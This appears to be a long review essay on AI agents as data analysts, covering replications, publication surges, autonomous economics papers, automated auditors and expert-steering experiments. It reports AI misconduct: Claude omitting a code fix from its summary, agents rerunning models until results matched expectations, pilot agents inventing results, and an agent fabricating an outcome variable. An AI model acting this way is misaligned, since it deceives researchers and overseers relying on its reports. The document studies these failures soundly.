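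Kucharski's test shows that an AI analyst can report false findings, but not how often it does. Two false findings in two sessions are compatible with any rate from about 16% to 100%. Even that range assumes that Kucharski would have written about the sessions whatever the result, and a session in which Claude correctly found nothing would have been less interesting to write about. The LessWrong post *outrunning your headlights* doesn't give a rate either. It reports that Claude often proposes a paper about a technique that lowers a model's training loss by 0.001, but not how many sessions went well.

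### Repeating a study of eye disease

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) did a more systematic evaluation, using a published analysis for comparison. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a study of 7,802 eyes with a form of macular degeneration, which damages central vision. Doctors at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated these eyes with injections over 12 years. The original study used survival analysis, which analyzes the time until an event, such as an eye's vision reaching 70 letters on a standard chart.

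Wu and colleagues used three versions of the Claude software, with different amounts of autonomy, and three kinds of request. In the first kind of request, Claude only had to propose research questions. In the second, the researchers described the outcomes, and Claude had to write a statistical plan and carry it out. In the third, they gave Claude a detailed plan. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 finished.

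| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposing questions | 18 questions, rated 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty |
| Writing a plan | All 9 plans named the right general methods |
| Estimating median times to an event | Nearly identical in all 17 completed runs |
| Selecting patients and fitting regressions | Repeated errors, some of which changed the results |
| Copying results into the text | Accurate in nearly all runs |
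| Interpreting the results | 8 of 17 summaries fully satisfactory, 7 with a minor issue, 2 with serious ones |

Good plans did not always lead to good code. One of the two best plans treated vision as a continuous measure in the regression, in steps of five letters, but the code split vision into categories and crashed. Claude then fixed and reran the analysis, but didn't mention this in its summary. The run with the vaguest plan, however, selected its patients correctly.

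As on P-Bench, repeating the analysis didn't expose the errors. In all six runs where the two less autonomous versions of Claude wrote their own plans, the analysis of the first outcome included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because Claude treated a value exactly on a boundary as outside the range. This mistake hardly changed the median times. With the researchers' plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes.

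Claude then made a different error by including the number of injections in the regression, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In the original analysis, eyes that started with five more letters of vision reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate. Claude's figure was 22% to 26% in four of the eight completed runs and close to the original in the other four, so the extra variable can't fully explain the lower figures. Wu and colleagues' table also describes the number of injections as a required variable, which doesn't fit their account of the plan.

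### Assumptions nobody checked

The regression in this study assumes *proportional hazards*, meaning that a variable multiplies the rate of the event by the same factor throughout the 12 years. If good initial vision helps a lot in the first year and not at all in the tenth, a single ratio is inaccurate for both years. Claude mentioned this assumption in one of the original runs but never tested it. When Wu and colleagues later asked for checks and corrections, Claude carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. As in Kucharski's first session, the model could do the work but did not do it until asked.

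The checks showed that the published analysis had the same faults. Several of its variables violated the proportional hazards assumption, and its code ignored the clustering of observations within patients, such as two eyes belonging to one person. Claude made the same omissions without having seen that code. A run could therefore match the reference and still be wrong. Answer keys taken from published research have this weakness, which also affects the interpretation scores, because the graders marked summaries down for departing from the original paper.

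In one of the two seriously flawed summaries, Claude reported that the drug aflibercept helped eyes reach 70 letters sooner and concluded that it was superior, while the original paper had found no such effect. The paper's regression was faulty, so its finding doesn't settle whether Claude's estimate was wrong. Even if the estimate was right, recommending a drug based on these data would be an over-interpretation, because doctors chose who received which drug.

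In the other summary, Claude had split the patients' histories into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. As a result, it reported that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical but presented it as a finding instead of looking for a mistake. The faulty analysis also looked better than the correct one, scoring 0.867 rather than 0.749 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients.

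The summaries had relatively few problems with causal language. Most described associations as associations, and four explicitly ruled out a causal reading within the analysis itself. Claude can evidently write a cautious summary of a faulty regression. Wu and colleagues tested one model, which now has a successor, on one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the figure of 8 of 17 is not an error rate for clinical research. The evaluation is most useful for showing where the errors were, which was mainly in code that ran without error messages.

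### A surge of papers from one health survey

If AI analysts often produce findings like Kucharski's, some of those findings should appear in journals. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a natural place to look. It combines interviews, medical examinations and laboratory tests of about 10,000 Americans in each two-year round, and anyone can download the data. The latest round has more than 700 variables, which make about 245,000 pairs. If none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would still be significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

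Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that link a single predictor to a single health condition. They found 341 in 147 journals:

| Year of publication | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, up to 9 October | 190 |

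Most of these papers follow one template: pick a predictor and a disease, adjust for factors such as age, sex and smoking, and report an odds ratio. Suchak and colleagues object that conditions such as depression have many interacting causes, which a study of one factor at a time will miss. The survey also recruits new people for each round and examines them only once, so it usually can't show whether the supposed cause came first. Some variables are a predictor in one paper and an outcome in another. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is linked to gum disease in one study and is the outcome of a health-behaviour score in another.

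Many of the papers also use only some of the available years. The survey has data on diabetes from 1999 to 2020, but one paper on diabetes and an inflammation index covered 2003 to 2018 and another covered 2017 to 2020. Of 14 papers on this index, 10 left out available years. Researchers would produce this pattern if they tried several time windows and reported the most favourable one. They may also have innocent reasons, such as needing control variables that the survey didn't collect in every round.

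### How many of the depression findings survive

Twenty-eight of the papers link something to depression, from muscle mass to blood cadmium. Each reports one significant result without correcting for the others. Suchak and colleagues treated them as 28 tests in one study and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. For *m* tests, it multiplies the *k*th smallest p-value by

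*m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / *k*,

and then, if a larger p-value ends up with a smaller adjusted value, uses that value instead. With 28 tests, the numerator is about 110. Muscle mass and a waist index, both with p = 0.008, share 14th and 15th place, and their adjusted value is 0.008 × 110/15 = 0.059. Only the 13 findings ahead of them remain significant.

This result depends heavily on the choice of correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg method omits the sum in brackets, which covers any kind of dependence between the tests. The largest of the 28 p-values is 0.044, and 0.044 × 28/28 is still 0.044, so all 28 findings would remain significant. Bonferroni's correction would leave 12. The problem is that the list contains only significant results, and nobody knows how many analyses found nothing and were never published.

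Twelve of the p-values are below 0.001, three are between 0.001 and 0.02, and 13 are between 0.02 and 0.05. Real effects that a study can easily detect tend to produce very small p-values. We would expect a cluster just under 0.05 if some of the findings were chance results that were published because they happened to be significant. With so few papers, this pattern is only suggestive, and it can't identify which findings are false.

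Correction would not help with confounding. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vitamin D. Three NHANES papers report that people with low vitamin D in their blood are more often depressed. A more careful analysis of the survey found that the association disappears after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people can afford enough food. People who eat badly may get less vitamin D and also be more depressed, so a supplement might do nothing for their mood. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them and the careful one had 2, so a reader who goes by the number of papers or citations will reach the wrong conclusion.

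### Whether AI caused the surge

Suchak and colleagues attribute the surge partly to AI, but they inferred this from the timing and style of the papers. They recorded each paper's variables, survey years, journal and affiliation, but not whether its authors had used AI. Their counts suggest that the increase began for some other reason, because the number of papers tripled in 2022, from 11 to 33, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year.

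There are other plausible causes. Free software packages for downloading and analysing the survey already existed. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group can build a matrix of the survey's variables and correlate them all in search of significant results, which an ordinary script can do. This method would clearly be useful to paper mills, businesses that write papers for paying clients. Incentives to publish in China may also have played a part, since 2 of 25 papers had a lead affiliation there up to 2020, compared with 292 of 316 from 2021 onwards.

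Later work by Maupin and colleagues makes a role for AI more plausible. They found 411 NHANES papers that repeat the same predictor and outcome in the same population. Six papers relating the same measure of diet and lifestyle to chronic kidney disease appeared within a year. These repeats rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Twice as many papers make about four times as many possible pairs, so we would expect some increase, but much less than 17-fold.

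They also tested whether language models could produce such papers, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite three published papers with changed numbers. Each paper took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no single source that accounted for more than 5% of the text, the level at which editors usually start to worry. The test shows that someone could mass-produce papers this way, but it is not evidence that anyone did. Maupin and colleagues state that their counts do not reveal the mechanism. Even if AI wrote many of the papers, a person or a simple script may have chosen the variables and run the regressions. The surge is therefore good evidence that mechanical analysis can get past peer review, but poor evidence about the judgment of AI analysts.

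Journals have begun to respond. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, report that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, and suggest how editors and reviewers can recognise them. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* set out what authors should report when they use open datasets. According to Maupin and colleagues, publishers' actions may have diverted weak papers elsewhere instead of reducing their number. This makes trends hard to interpret, since a fall in NHANES papers could simply mean that the same people had switched to another dataset.

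### Papers written without people

The papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) are known to be the work of AI agents, which choose a question, download public data, run the analysis and write a complete economics paper. According to Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched the project at the University of Zurich because governments never rigorously evaluate most of their policies. By April 2026 the agents had produced about 1,000 papers. The project publishes everything, including its failures, and warns that nobody should base policy on the papers because they haven't been peer reviewed.

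Another language model compares the papers in pairs, some of them against articles from leading economics journals. Its instructions tell it to reward credible identification even when the result is null, and to penalise failed checks and violated assumptions. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, analysed the scores of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The averages were 1,263 and 1,743 on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. On the usual version of that scale, a gap of 480 points means that the average human paper would win

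1 / (1 + 10^(−480/400)) = 94%

of its matches against the average AI paper. The human papers come from the top of the profession, so the gap says little about how the agents compare with a typical economist. The judge also works from the manuscript. If the authors of a paper confidently assert that an assumption holds, a language model may have no way to find out that it doesn't.

Zampa found that AI papers scored higher when their topics were close to much of the existing economics literature, but human papers did not. That fits the idea that agents do best when they can follow a familiar template. But the judge may prefer familiar topics, and 41 human papers are too few to rule this out.

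The agents' choice of methods supports the same conclusion. Velikov's *AI One-Shot Papers* summarises the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham's review of 592 APE papers. Nearly 74% of them mention difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35% of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research network. The method is easy to run, which may be why agents favour it. Its result is a causal effect only if the groups with and without the policy would have changed equally in its absence, an assumption called *parallel trends*. Suppose that, even without a new law, employment would have fallen by 2% in the states that passed it and by 1% elsewhere. Difference-in-differences would then give an estimated loss of one percentage point, even if the law had no effect. To judge whether the trends would have been parallel, an analyst needs to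 know why those states passed the law.

A preference for difference-in-differences isn't an error in itself. The APE agents evaluate policies with public data, for which the method is often the natural choice, whereas the working papers cover a wider range of questions. Goldsmith-Pinkham questions whether an automated system can exercise the judgment that the method requires, and we can't tell that from how often the agents use it. Because the project publishes all its output, an expert could estimate how often the designs fail by checking the code and assumptions of 100 randomly chosen papers, though the estimate would apply only to this system.

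### A false alarm about significance

Scott Cunningham, an economist who writes a newsletter about causal inference, examined whether the agents had manipulated their results to reach significance. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* reports that he used Claude Code to collect 651 APE papers and an OpenAI model to extract information from them. The estimates seemed to bunch at twice their standard error, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. In March 2026, he published this as evidence that the agents had searched for significant results.

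Three days later, Cunningham retracted the claim. According to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' guide to the newsletter, a reader's question had led to the discovery of a rounding error. Cunningham had divided rounded estimates by rounded standard errors. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 2. But the unrounded estimate could be between 0.015 and 0.025 and the standard error between 0.005 and 0.015, so the true ratio could be between 1 and 5. Rounding small numbers to a few decimals often produces a ratio of exactly 2 in this way. When Cunningham dropped the cases with a ratio of exactly 2, the measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, leaving almost no excess.

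The false alarm is itself an example of applying a statistical method mechanically. Cunningham, a human expert working with AI tools, ran a standard test for manipulation on rounded data, although the test needs exact values. Another person noticed the error, which had changed the conclusion.

Manuscripts contain only the analyses that an agent chose to report, so the corrected figure doesn't prove that the APE agents never searched for a preferred result. Claude Code also records its reasoning and abandoned work in logs. In *Claude Code 50* (2026), Cunningham describes looking at these logs from a separate experiment, in which agents estimated the effect of the minimum wage after receiving different hints about what to expect. Some agents ran a model, looked at the estimate and wrote that they would try another model because the result was not what they had expected. They did this even though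 Cunningham had made them read a review article full of warnings about one of the methods involved.

The post doesn't state how many agents behaved this way, and the hints may have encouraged it. But the logs record a step that neither the final paper nor a test for bunching can reveal. Cunningham doubts that journals could solve the problem by asking authors to submit their logs, because they could easily delete the incriminating parts.

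## Trials of prompts, training and automated auditors

Claude withdrew a false finding when Kucharski questioned it, and it ran missing checks when Wu and colleagues asked for them. In both cases, a person had to know that something needed checking. A program could instead send a standard question after every analysis, developers could train models to check without being asked, or a second model could review the work.

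### Asking the model to reconsider

Okumura tested the cheapest of these remedies on the advice prompts about generative AI. After the model had answered the manager, it received one more message in the same session: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The message didn't mention confounders or any other specific problem. An answer again counted as cautious if it named at least one specific alternative explanation:

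| Model | Cautious at first | Cautious after the request | Share of incautious answers that became cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 98.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 8 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 71.4% |

The request never made a cautious answer less cautious. Sonnet's 11 cautious answers, for example, stayed cautious, and another 45 became so. The added caution was right, because none of the six scenarios contained enough evidence for a causal claim. But a model that responds to any such request by listing possible confounders would have done just as well. To rule this out, Okumura would have needed a scenario in which the causal claim was justified, such as a company that drew lots to decide which offices got an AI tool. A good analyst asked to reconsider that case would cite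 the lottery and keep the conclusion.

The request also hinted at what would score well on the scale, and Okumura didn't compare it with a neutral request such as "please think about it again". Most of the advice prompts left out the data, so the models could usually name only problems that might affect any study of AI adoption. The experiment therefore shows that models will raise causal problems when asked, but not that they can tell which problems matter in a particular dataset.

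Some models already reject too many valid claims. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model, rejected 60% of valid claims about associations. Chang also warns that an overly sceptical tone in the prompt can make a model refuse too often. An overall accuracy score can hide this problem, because a model that rejects everything scores 90% on a test with 90 flawed claims and 10 valid ones.

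*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the acceptance of valid claims separately from the rejection of flawed ones. The valid claims include cases based on lotteries and natural experiments, while the flawed ones include cases of confounding and reverse causation. On some questions the model should decline to answer, and it gets credit only if it names the specific problem and the information that would resolve it, so "more research is needed" earns no credit. Testing Okumura's request on these cases would show whether it improves judgment or only adds caveats.

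Criticism can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had a second model, which did not see the answer key, criticise five older models' answers to causal problems. The most demanding form of criticism named the suspected error and required the answering model to write out a causal graph before concluding. It raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and 8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lowered it by 2.2 points for GPT-4o.

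These net changes result from larger changes in both directions. GPT-4o initially got 518 of every 1,000 problems right. The criticism overturned 22.3% of those answers, or about 116, and corrected only about 94 wrong ones. In all five models, roughly half of the errors the procedure detected remained in the final answer. The lost answers show that a program which challenges every analysis will damage some good ones, but they don't measure excessive scepticism about valid claims, because every problem contained a trap such as a confounder.

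### Training on simulated tasks

Miao and colleagues trained two small open models to test hypotheses and called them Fisher-R1. Few published analyses come with a checked answer, so they generated 8,642 tasks by simulation. A language model wrote a script for each of 27 statistical methods. Each script produces data that suit the method, runs the method on them and stores the p-value as the answer. The tasks vary in topic, sample size and strength of effect, and some have no effect. Some requests mention a relevant feature of the data, such as clustering, and others leave the model being trained to find it.

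Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked through 4,611 of the tasks, following the same steps in each. It inspected the columns, looked at distributions and missing values, checked the assumptions of a candidate method, chose and ran an analysis, and stated a conclusion. Miao and colleagues kept the 3,851 solutions that agreed with the answer key and trained the small models to imitate them.

In the last stage, the model attempted each task eight times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the model reports *p* and the reference value is *p*₀, the reward is

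0.9 × e^(−|*z*(*p*) − *z*(*p*₀)|) + 0.1 × *D*,

where *D* is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, and *z* is the bell-curve scale from P-Bench's strict score. Suppose that the model reports 0.001 when the reference value is 0.20. The *z* values are 3.29 and 1.28, so the closeness term is e^(−2.01), or 0.13. The decision is also wrong, which leaves a total reward of 0.12. An attempt that reports 0.15 would earn 0.87. The formula caps *z* at 5, so reporting 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹⁰ costs nothing.

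Miao and colleagues compared this training with two cheaper methods. One retrieves documentation for the three most relevant functions in the statistical language R. The other trains the model on the data from StatQA, the older multiple-choice test. These are the results on P-Bench's hard tasks for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

| | 7B: right decision | 7B: strict score | 14B: right decision | 14B: strict score |
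|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.5% | 13.2% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Retrieved documentation | 39.2% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| StatQA training | 47.1% | 21.2% | 55.3% | 27.3% |
| Fisher-R1 | 63.4% | 30.6% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The trained 7B model made more correct decisions than GPT-5.4 (58.3%), but more than two-thirds of the 7B model's answers still failed under the strict score. Documentation and StatQA training were less reliable on the easy tasks. The first lowered the 7B model's correct decisions from 61.4% to 56.7%, and the second lowered the 14B model's from 78.5% to 75.4%.

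Much of the gain came from finishing more analyses. In one run of the 7B model on all 425 tasks, training reduced operational failures from 185 to 36. Strict successes rose from 124 to 212, but only from 52% to 54% of the tasks without an operational failure. This comparison is a little unfair to Fisher-R1, because the tasks that only the trained model could finish were probably harder. Errors in the choice of method fell from 21% to 7% of the tasks without an operational failure.

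Of the 88 additional successes, 35 came from tasks that call for Spearman's correlation, on which the model improved from 7 to 42 out of 55. In the tumour-purity task, Fisher-R1 used Spearman's correlation and reached the reference decision. The counts don't show whether the model learned to assess the influence of outliers or simply to use rank correlation when the choice was unclear.

The worked examples alone didn't improve accuracy. After imitating them, the 7B model made the right decision on 33.5% of the hard tasks, slightly fewer than before. Training with the reward alone gave 52.3%, and the two together gave 63.4%. A model can evidently learn to imitate the steps of checking assumptions without choosing better methods, although the examples helped when training also rewarded the result.

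The reward doesn't penalize over-interpretation, so a model that reports the right p-value and then calls a correlation an effect still gets full marks. Every training task has an answer, so the model never learns to decline a question that the data can't answer. Only 60 of the 8,642 tasks had missing or absurd values added, which may help explain why Fisher-R1 remained weak on flawed data. Miao and colleagues trained only small models, and larger ones that already finish their analyses may gain less.

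### What an auditor can and cannot remove

Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an *auditor*, a second model that reviews an analyst's work for validity. They gave it the full transcript of each run, including code and output, and told it to act as a critical journal reviewer. It scored each run from 0 to 10 on 13 dimensions, such as whether the analysis addressed the given estimand, accounted for clustering and based its conclusion on more than the p-value. The auditor needed the transcript because some agents in pilot runs had invented their results, and others had recalled published findings about soccer referees instead of analysing the file.

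The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. It rejected 21% to 23% of the analyses by the neutral, sceptical and enthusiastic personas, but 53% and 57% of those by the two personas told to find support. The rejected runs often involved searching through specifications or overstating the conclusion. However, 43% of the most extreme advocate's analyses passed, and the conclusions of the runs that passed still varied with the persona.

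Even a perfect auditor would leave some of this variation. Suppose there are ten valid ways to analyse the tutoring data, and two of them favour the software. An analyst who picks one at random will get a favourable result 20% of the time, whereas an advocate who tries all ten can report one every time. Both submit a valid analysis, so an auditor that judges validity has to approve both. The bias comes from choosing an analysis for its result, and the auditor can't tell from the analysis why it was chosen.

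A transcript can reveal such a search if it took place within one run. But a client can also run a neutral agent five times and keep the most favourable report. With the same ten analyses, the chance that at least one report favours the software is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and none of the five transcripts would show a search. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) proposes examining individual choices across a collection of runs, without showing the reviewer how each choice affects the result. This makes it easier to judge a choice on its merits, but only if the client hands over all the runs.

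### The auditors' own errors

Bertran and colleagues didn't measure how often the auditor was right, so the 67% pass rate can't be read as the share of analyses that were valid. They did find that the auditor didn't consistently notice when an agent had confused the direction of the effect, for example by claiming support when the estimate pointed the other way. This confusion occurred in under 1% of the analyses, and a simple program that compared the signs corrected it. The auditor was also one of the four models under review. It rejected 18% of its own model's analyses and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder, which may reflect better work by its own model, leniency towards its own style, or both.

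Researchers can measure an auditor's errors by planting flaws for it to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for one planted flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models. It could examine the models only by sending queries. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the three runs on each model always agreed, so it found 23 of the 24 flaws. It missed the weakest of the reversed effects. An ordinary script found all 24 flaws, but it was built in a way that almost guaranteed this.

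*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports similar success with fabricated results in scientific code. After four readings of each item, the auditor flagged 23 of 25 fabrications, often by working out the result itself. In one case, the reported value was 1,000 where the formula gives 1. The auditor also flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, and 8 of those flags were correct.

Auditors are worse at catching questionable choices than wrong numbers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested them on tasks for data-analysis agents in which experts had found 24 faults. A typical fault in such tasks is a reference analysis that adjusts for sex although the request never mentions it. The best model identified 13 of the 24 exactly, and five models together identified 20. Using several models therefore helps, but someone then has to sort through all their false alarms.

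An auditor has to read the report as well as the code. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent should stop because the data don't support the next step. Experts read 32 reports by agents that had taken a wrong route. Seventeen stated forbidden conclusions or recommended disqualified actions, while the other 15 withheld the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. An auditor that looked only at the code would have treated both groups alike. But when three language models judged such reports, they agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with one another.

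An auditor's review is less useful if the auditor has already seen another agent's opinion. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied auditors that review the work of a chain of agents, and found that they almost never raised a problem unless another agent had done so. After a false alarm in a chain of Claude agents, the auditor blamed someone in 62.6% of the cases where nothing was wrong, compared with 40.4% of the cases with a real defect. These chains weren't doing statistical analysis, but an auditor could be swayed in the same way if it reads the analyst's list of concerns before looking at the data.

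A consistency check can also pass reasoning that is coherent but wrong. Chang's judge, for example, tests only whether a model's verdict follows from its own reasoning. Chang and Geng found 51 causal problems that none of their criticism could fix, because the models produced orderly arguments for the wrong conclusion. An analysis of the tutoring software could overlook the energetic head teachers and still pass such a test.

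### A limit on false positives during the search

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that lets an agent run one test after another but requires stronger evidence to compensate. The name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses.

In their example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. One agent proposes something that should be true if the gene plays no such role, for instance that its activity does not correlate with that of related genes. This agent sees only the names and descriptions of the columns, so it can't pick a test because of a pattern in the data. A second model discards tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis. Another agent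 runs the test and returns a p-value, which POPPER converts into an *e-value*. The figures in the example fit the rule

*e* = 0.5 / √*p*.

POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. If that rate is 10%, the product must reach 10.

If there is no effect and the p-value is valid, the average value of *e* is 1. Running a series of tests is therefore like starting with one dollar and staking everything you have on a fair bet each round. Choosing when to stop can't make fair bets profitable on average. The chance of reaching ten dollars can't exceed one in ten, because otherwise stopping there would leave you with more than one dollar on average.

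For ZAP70, the first test gave *p* = 1 and so *e* = 0.5. The second gave *p* = 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The third test couldn't be completed, and the fourth gave *p* = 0.00047. The final product was 30.8, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis. This total implies that the failed test counted as *p* = 1, which halved the product. The protection makes it harder for a single test to be enough, since it reaches 10 only if its p-value is at or below 0.0025. Two tests with *p* = 0.01 are enough together, because 5 × 5 = 25.

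Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with a limit of 10% on DiscoveryBench, a set of hypotheses from six fields, and on hypotheses about which genes regulate immune proteins. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. The table shows the results for DiscoveryBench and interleukin-2, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model except in the last row:

| | DiscoveryBench: false positives | DiscoveryBench: real effects found | Interleukin-2: false positives | Interleukin-2: real effects found |
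|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 84.4% | 78.0% | 83.5% |

POPPER kept its false-positive rate close to the set limit and still found more than half of the real effects. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates similar to POPPER's on the interleukin-2 task but took almost ten times as long. That comparison was too small to rule out a substantial difference in accuracy.

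With the weaker model, the false positive rate rose to 78% under the same formula. The mathematical guarantee depends on the agents meeting certain conditions, including that every test is relevant and every p-value is valid. Human raters judged 77% of a sample of proposed tests to be strongly implied by the hypothesis, while POPPER's own checker approved 85%. The guarantee also requires that the models did not learn about the data during training, which is hard to ensure with public datasets.

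Applying a test mechanically would also break the guarantee. If an agent ignored the clustering in the tutoring data, where the real standard error is 2.43 times the computed one, it would get a p-value of 0.0025 or less by chance about 21% of the time. One such result would be enough for POPPER to accept a false hypothesis, and the agent can run several tests.

POPPER can also mistake a correlation for a cause. The second ZAP70 test looked for correlated gene activity across tissues. Tissues with many immune cells could show high activity in all of these genes even if ZAP70 regulated none of them, so rejecting the hypothesis of no correlation doesn't show that ZAP70 regulates them. The measured false positive rates wouldn't reveal this error, because shuffling a column also destroys the correlations that a confounder produced.

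## Human review, plans fixed in advance and reporting every reasonable analysis

Automated checks leave some decisions to people, such as what to estimate and which of several valid methods to use. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Human review is worth much less if the expert just adopts the agent's choices.

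### A coin flip that decided the analysis

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference. Each used Claude Code to analyse invented data from a farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The participants had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. On the way they faced four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the options:

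| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Difference-in-differences, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger producers more |

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and a hidden instruction told it to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants who ignored the agent would have picked its favoured option half the time, but they picked it 86% of the time. For the measure of productivity, the figure was 92%, according to *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*

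Only the choice of comparison concerns the method. The other three choices change the estimand, because the effect on yield per hectare for enrolled farms is a different quantity from the effect on yield per unit of cost for all members. The agent therefore influenced which question the analysis answered. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that the board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%, and that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

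A fifth coin flip set which recommendation the agent favoured. The share of participants who made a given recommendation was 17 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this second analysis exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86%.

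The participants' accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were defensible and the agent's arguments were honest, so following it wasn't a mistake in itself. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, so many participants probably hadn't formed an opinion of their own. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and in 39% of decisions the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

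The hidden instruction to favour one side makes the experiment somewhat artificial. The experiment also had only one task, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. But even without the instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In everyday use, it would therefore push most analysts in the same direction, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

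*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that neither experience, education nor low trust in AI reliably protected people from being misled by it. An article in The Transmitter describes a similar result that didn't involve AI. Estate agents with seven to nine years of experience relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did, but most of the estate agents denied it, while the students admitted it.

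The experts would not necessarily have done better alone. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. According to 新智元, 11 participants chose to work without AI, so the 55% is about six people. The 11 may also have differed in skill from the other participants. The figures are a poor estimate of what the agent contributed, but they do give reason not to assume that unaided human work is safer.

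A reviewer who looks only for errors would find nothing wrong with the choices in this experiment, so the reviewer also has to ask which alternatives the analyst considered and how they would have affected the result. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. KIberblick recommends writing down one's own preference before prompting. That may help, but the participants who switched sides had a preference too. The experiment didn't test any of these suggestions.

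### Whether people catch an agent's errors

Every option in the farming experiment was defensible, so it can't show how well people catch mistakes. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 professionals, including designers, software engineers and data scientists, a task that a large American company had used for hiring. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped them.

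The data don't record which employees left, as the instructions stated. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the task without further guidance, it made up a substitute from other columns and then predicted the substitute from those same columns. For example, if the agent marks everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave and then uses working hours as a predictor, the model will be almost perfectly accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule.

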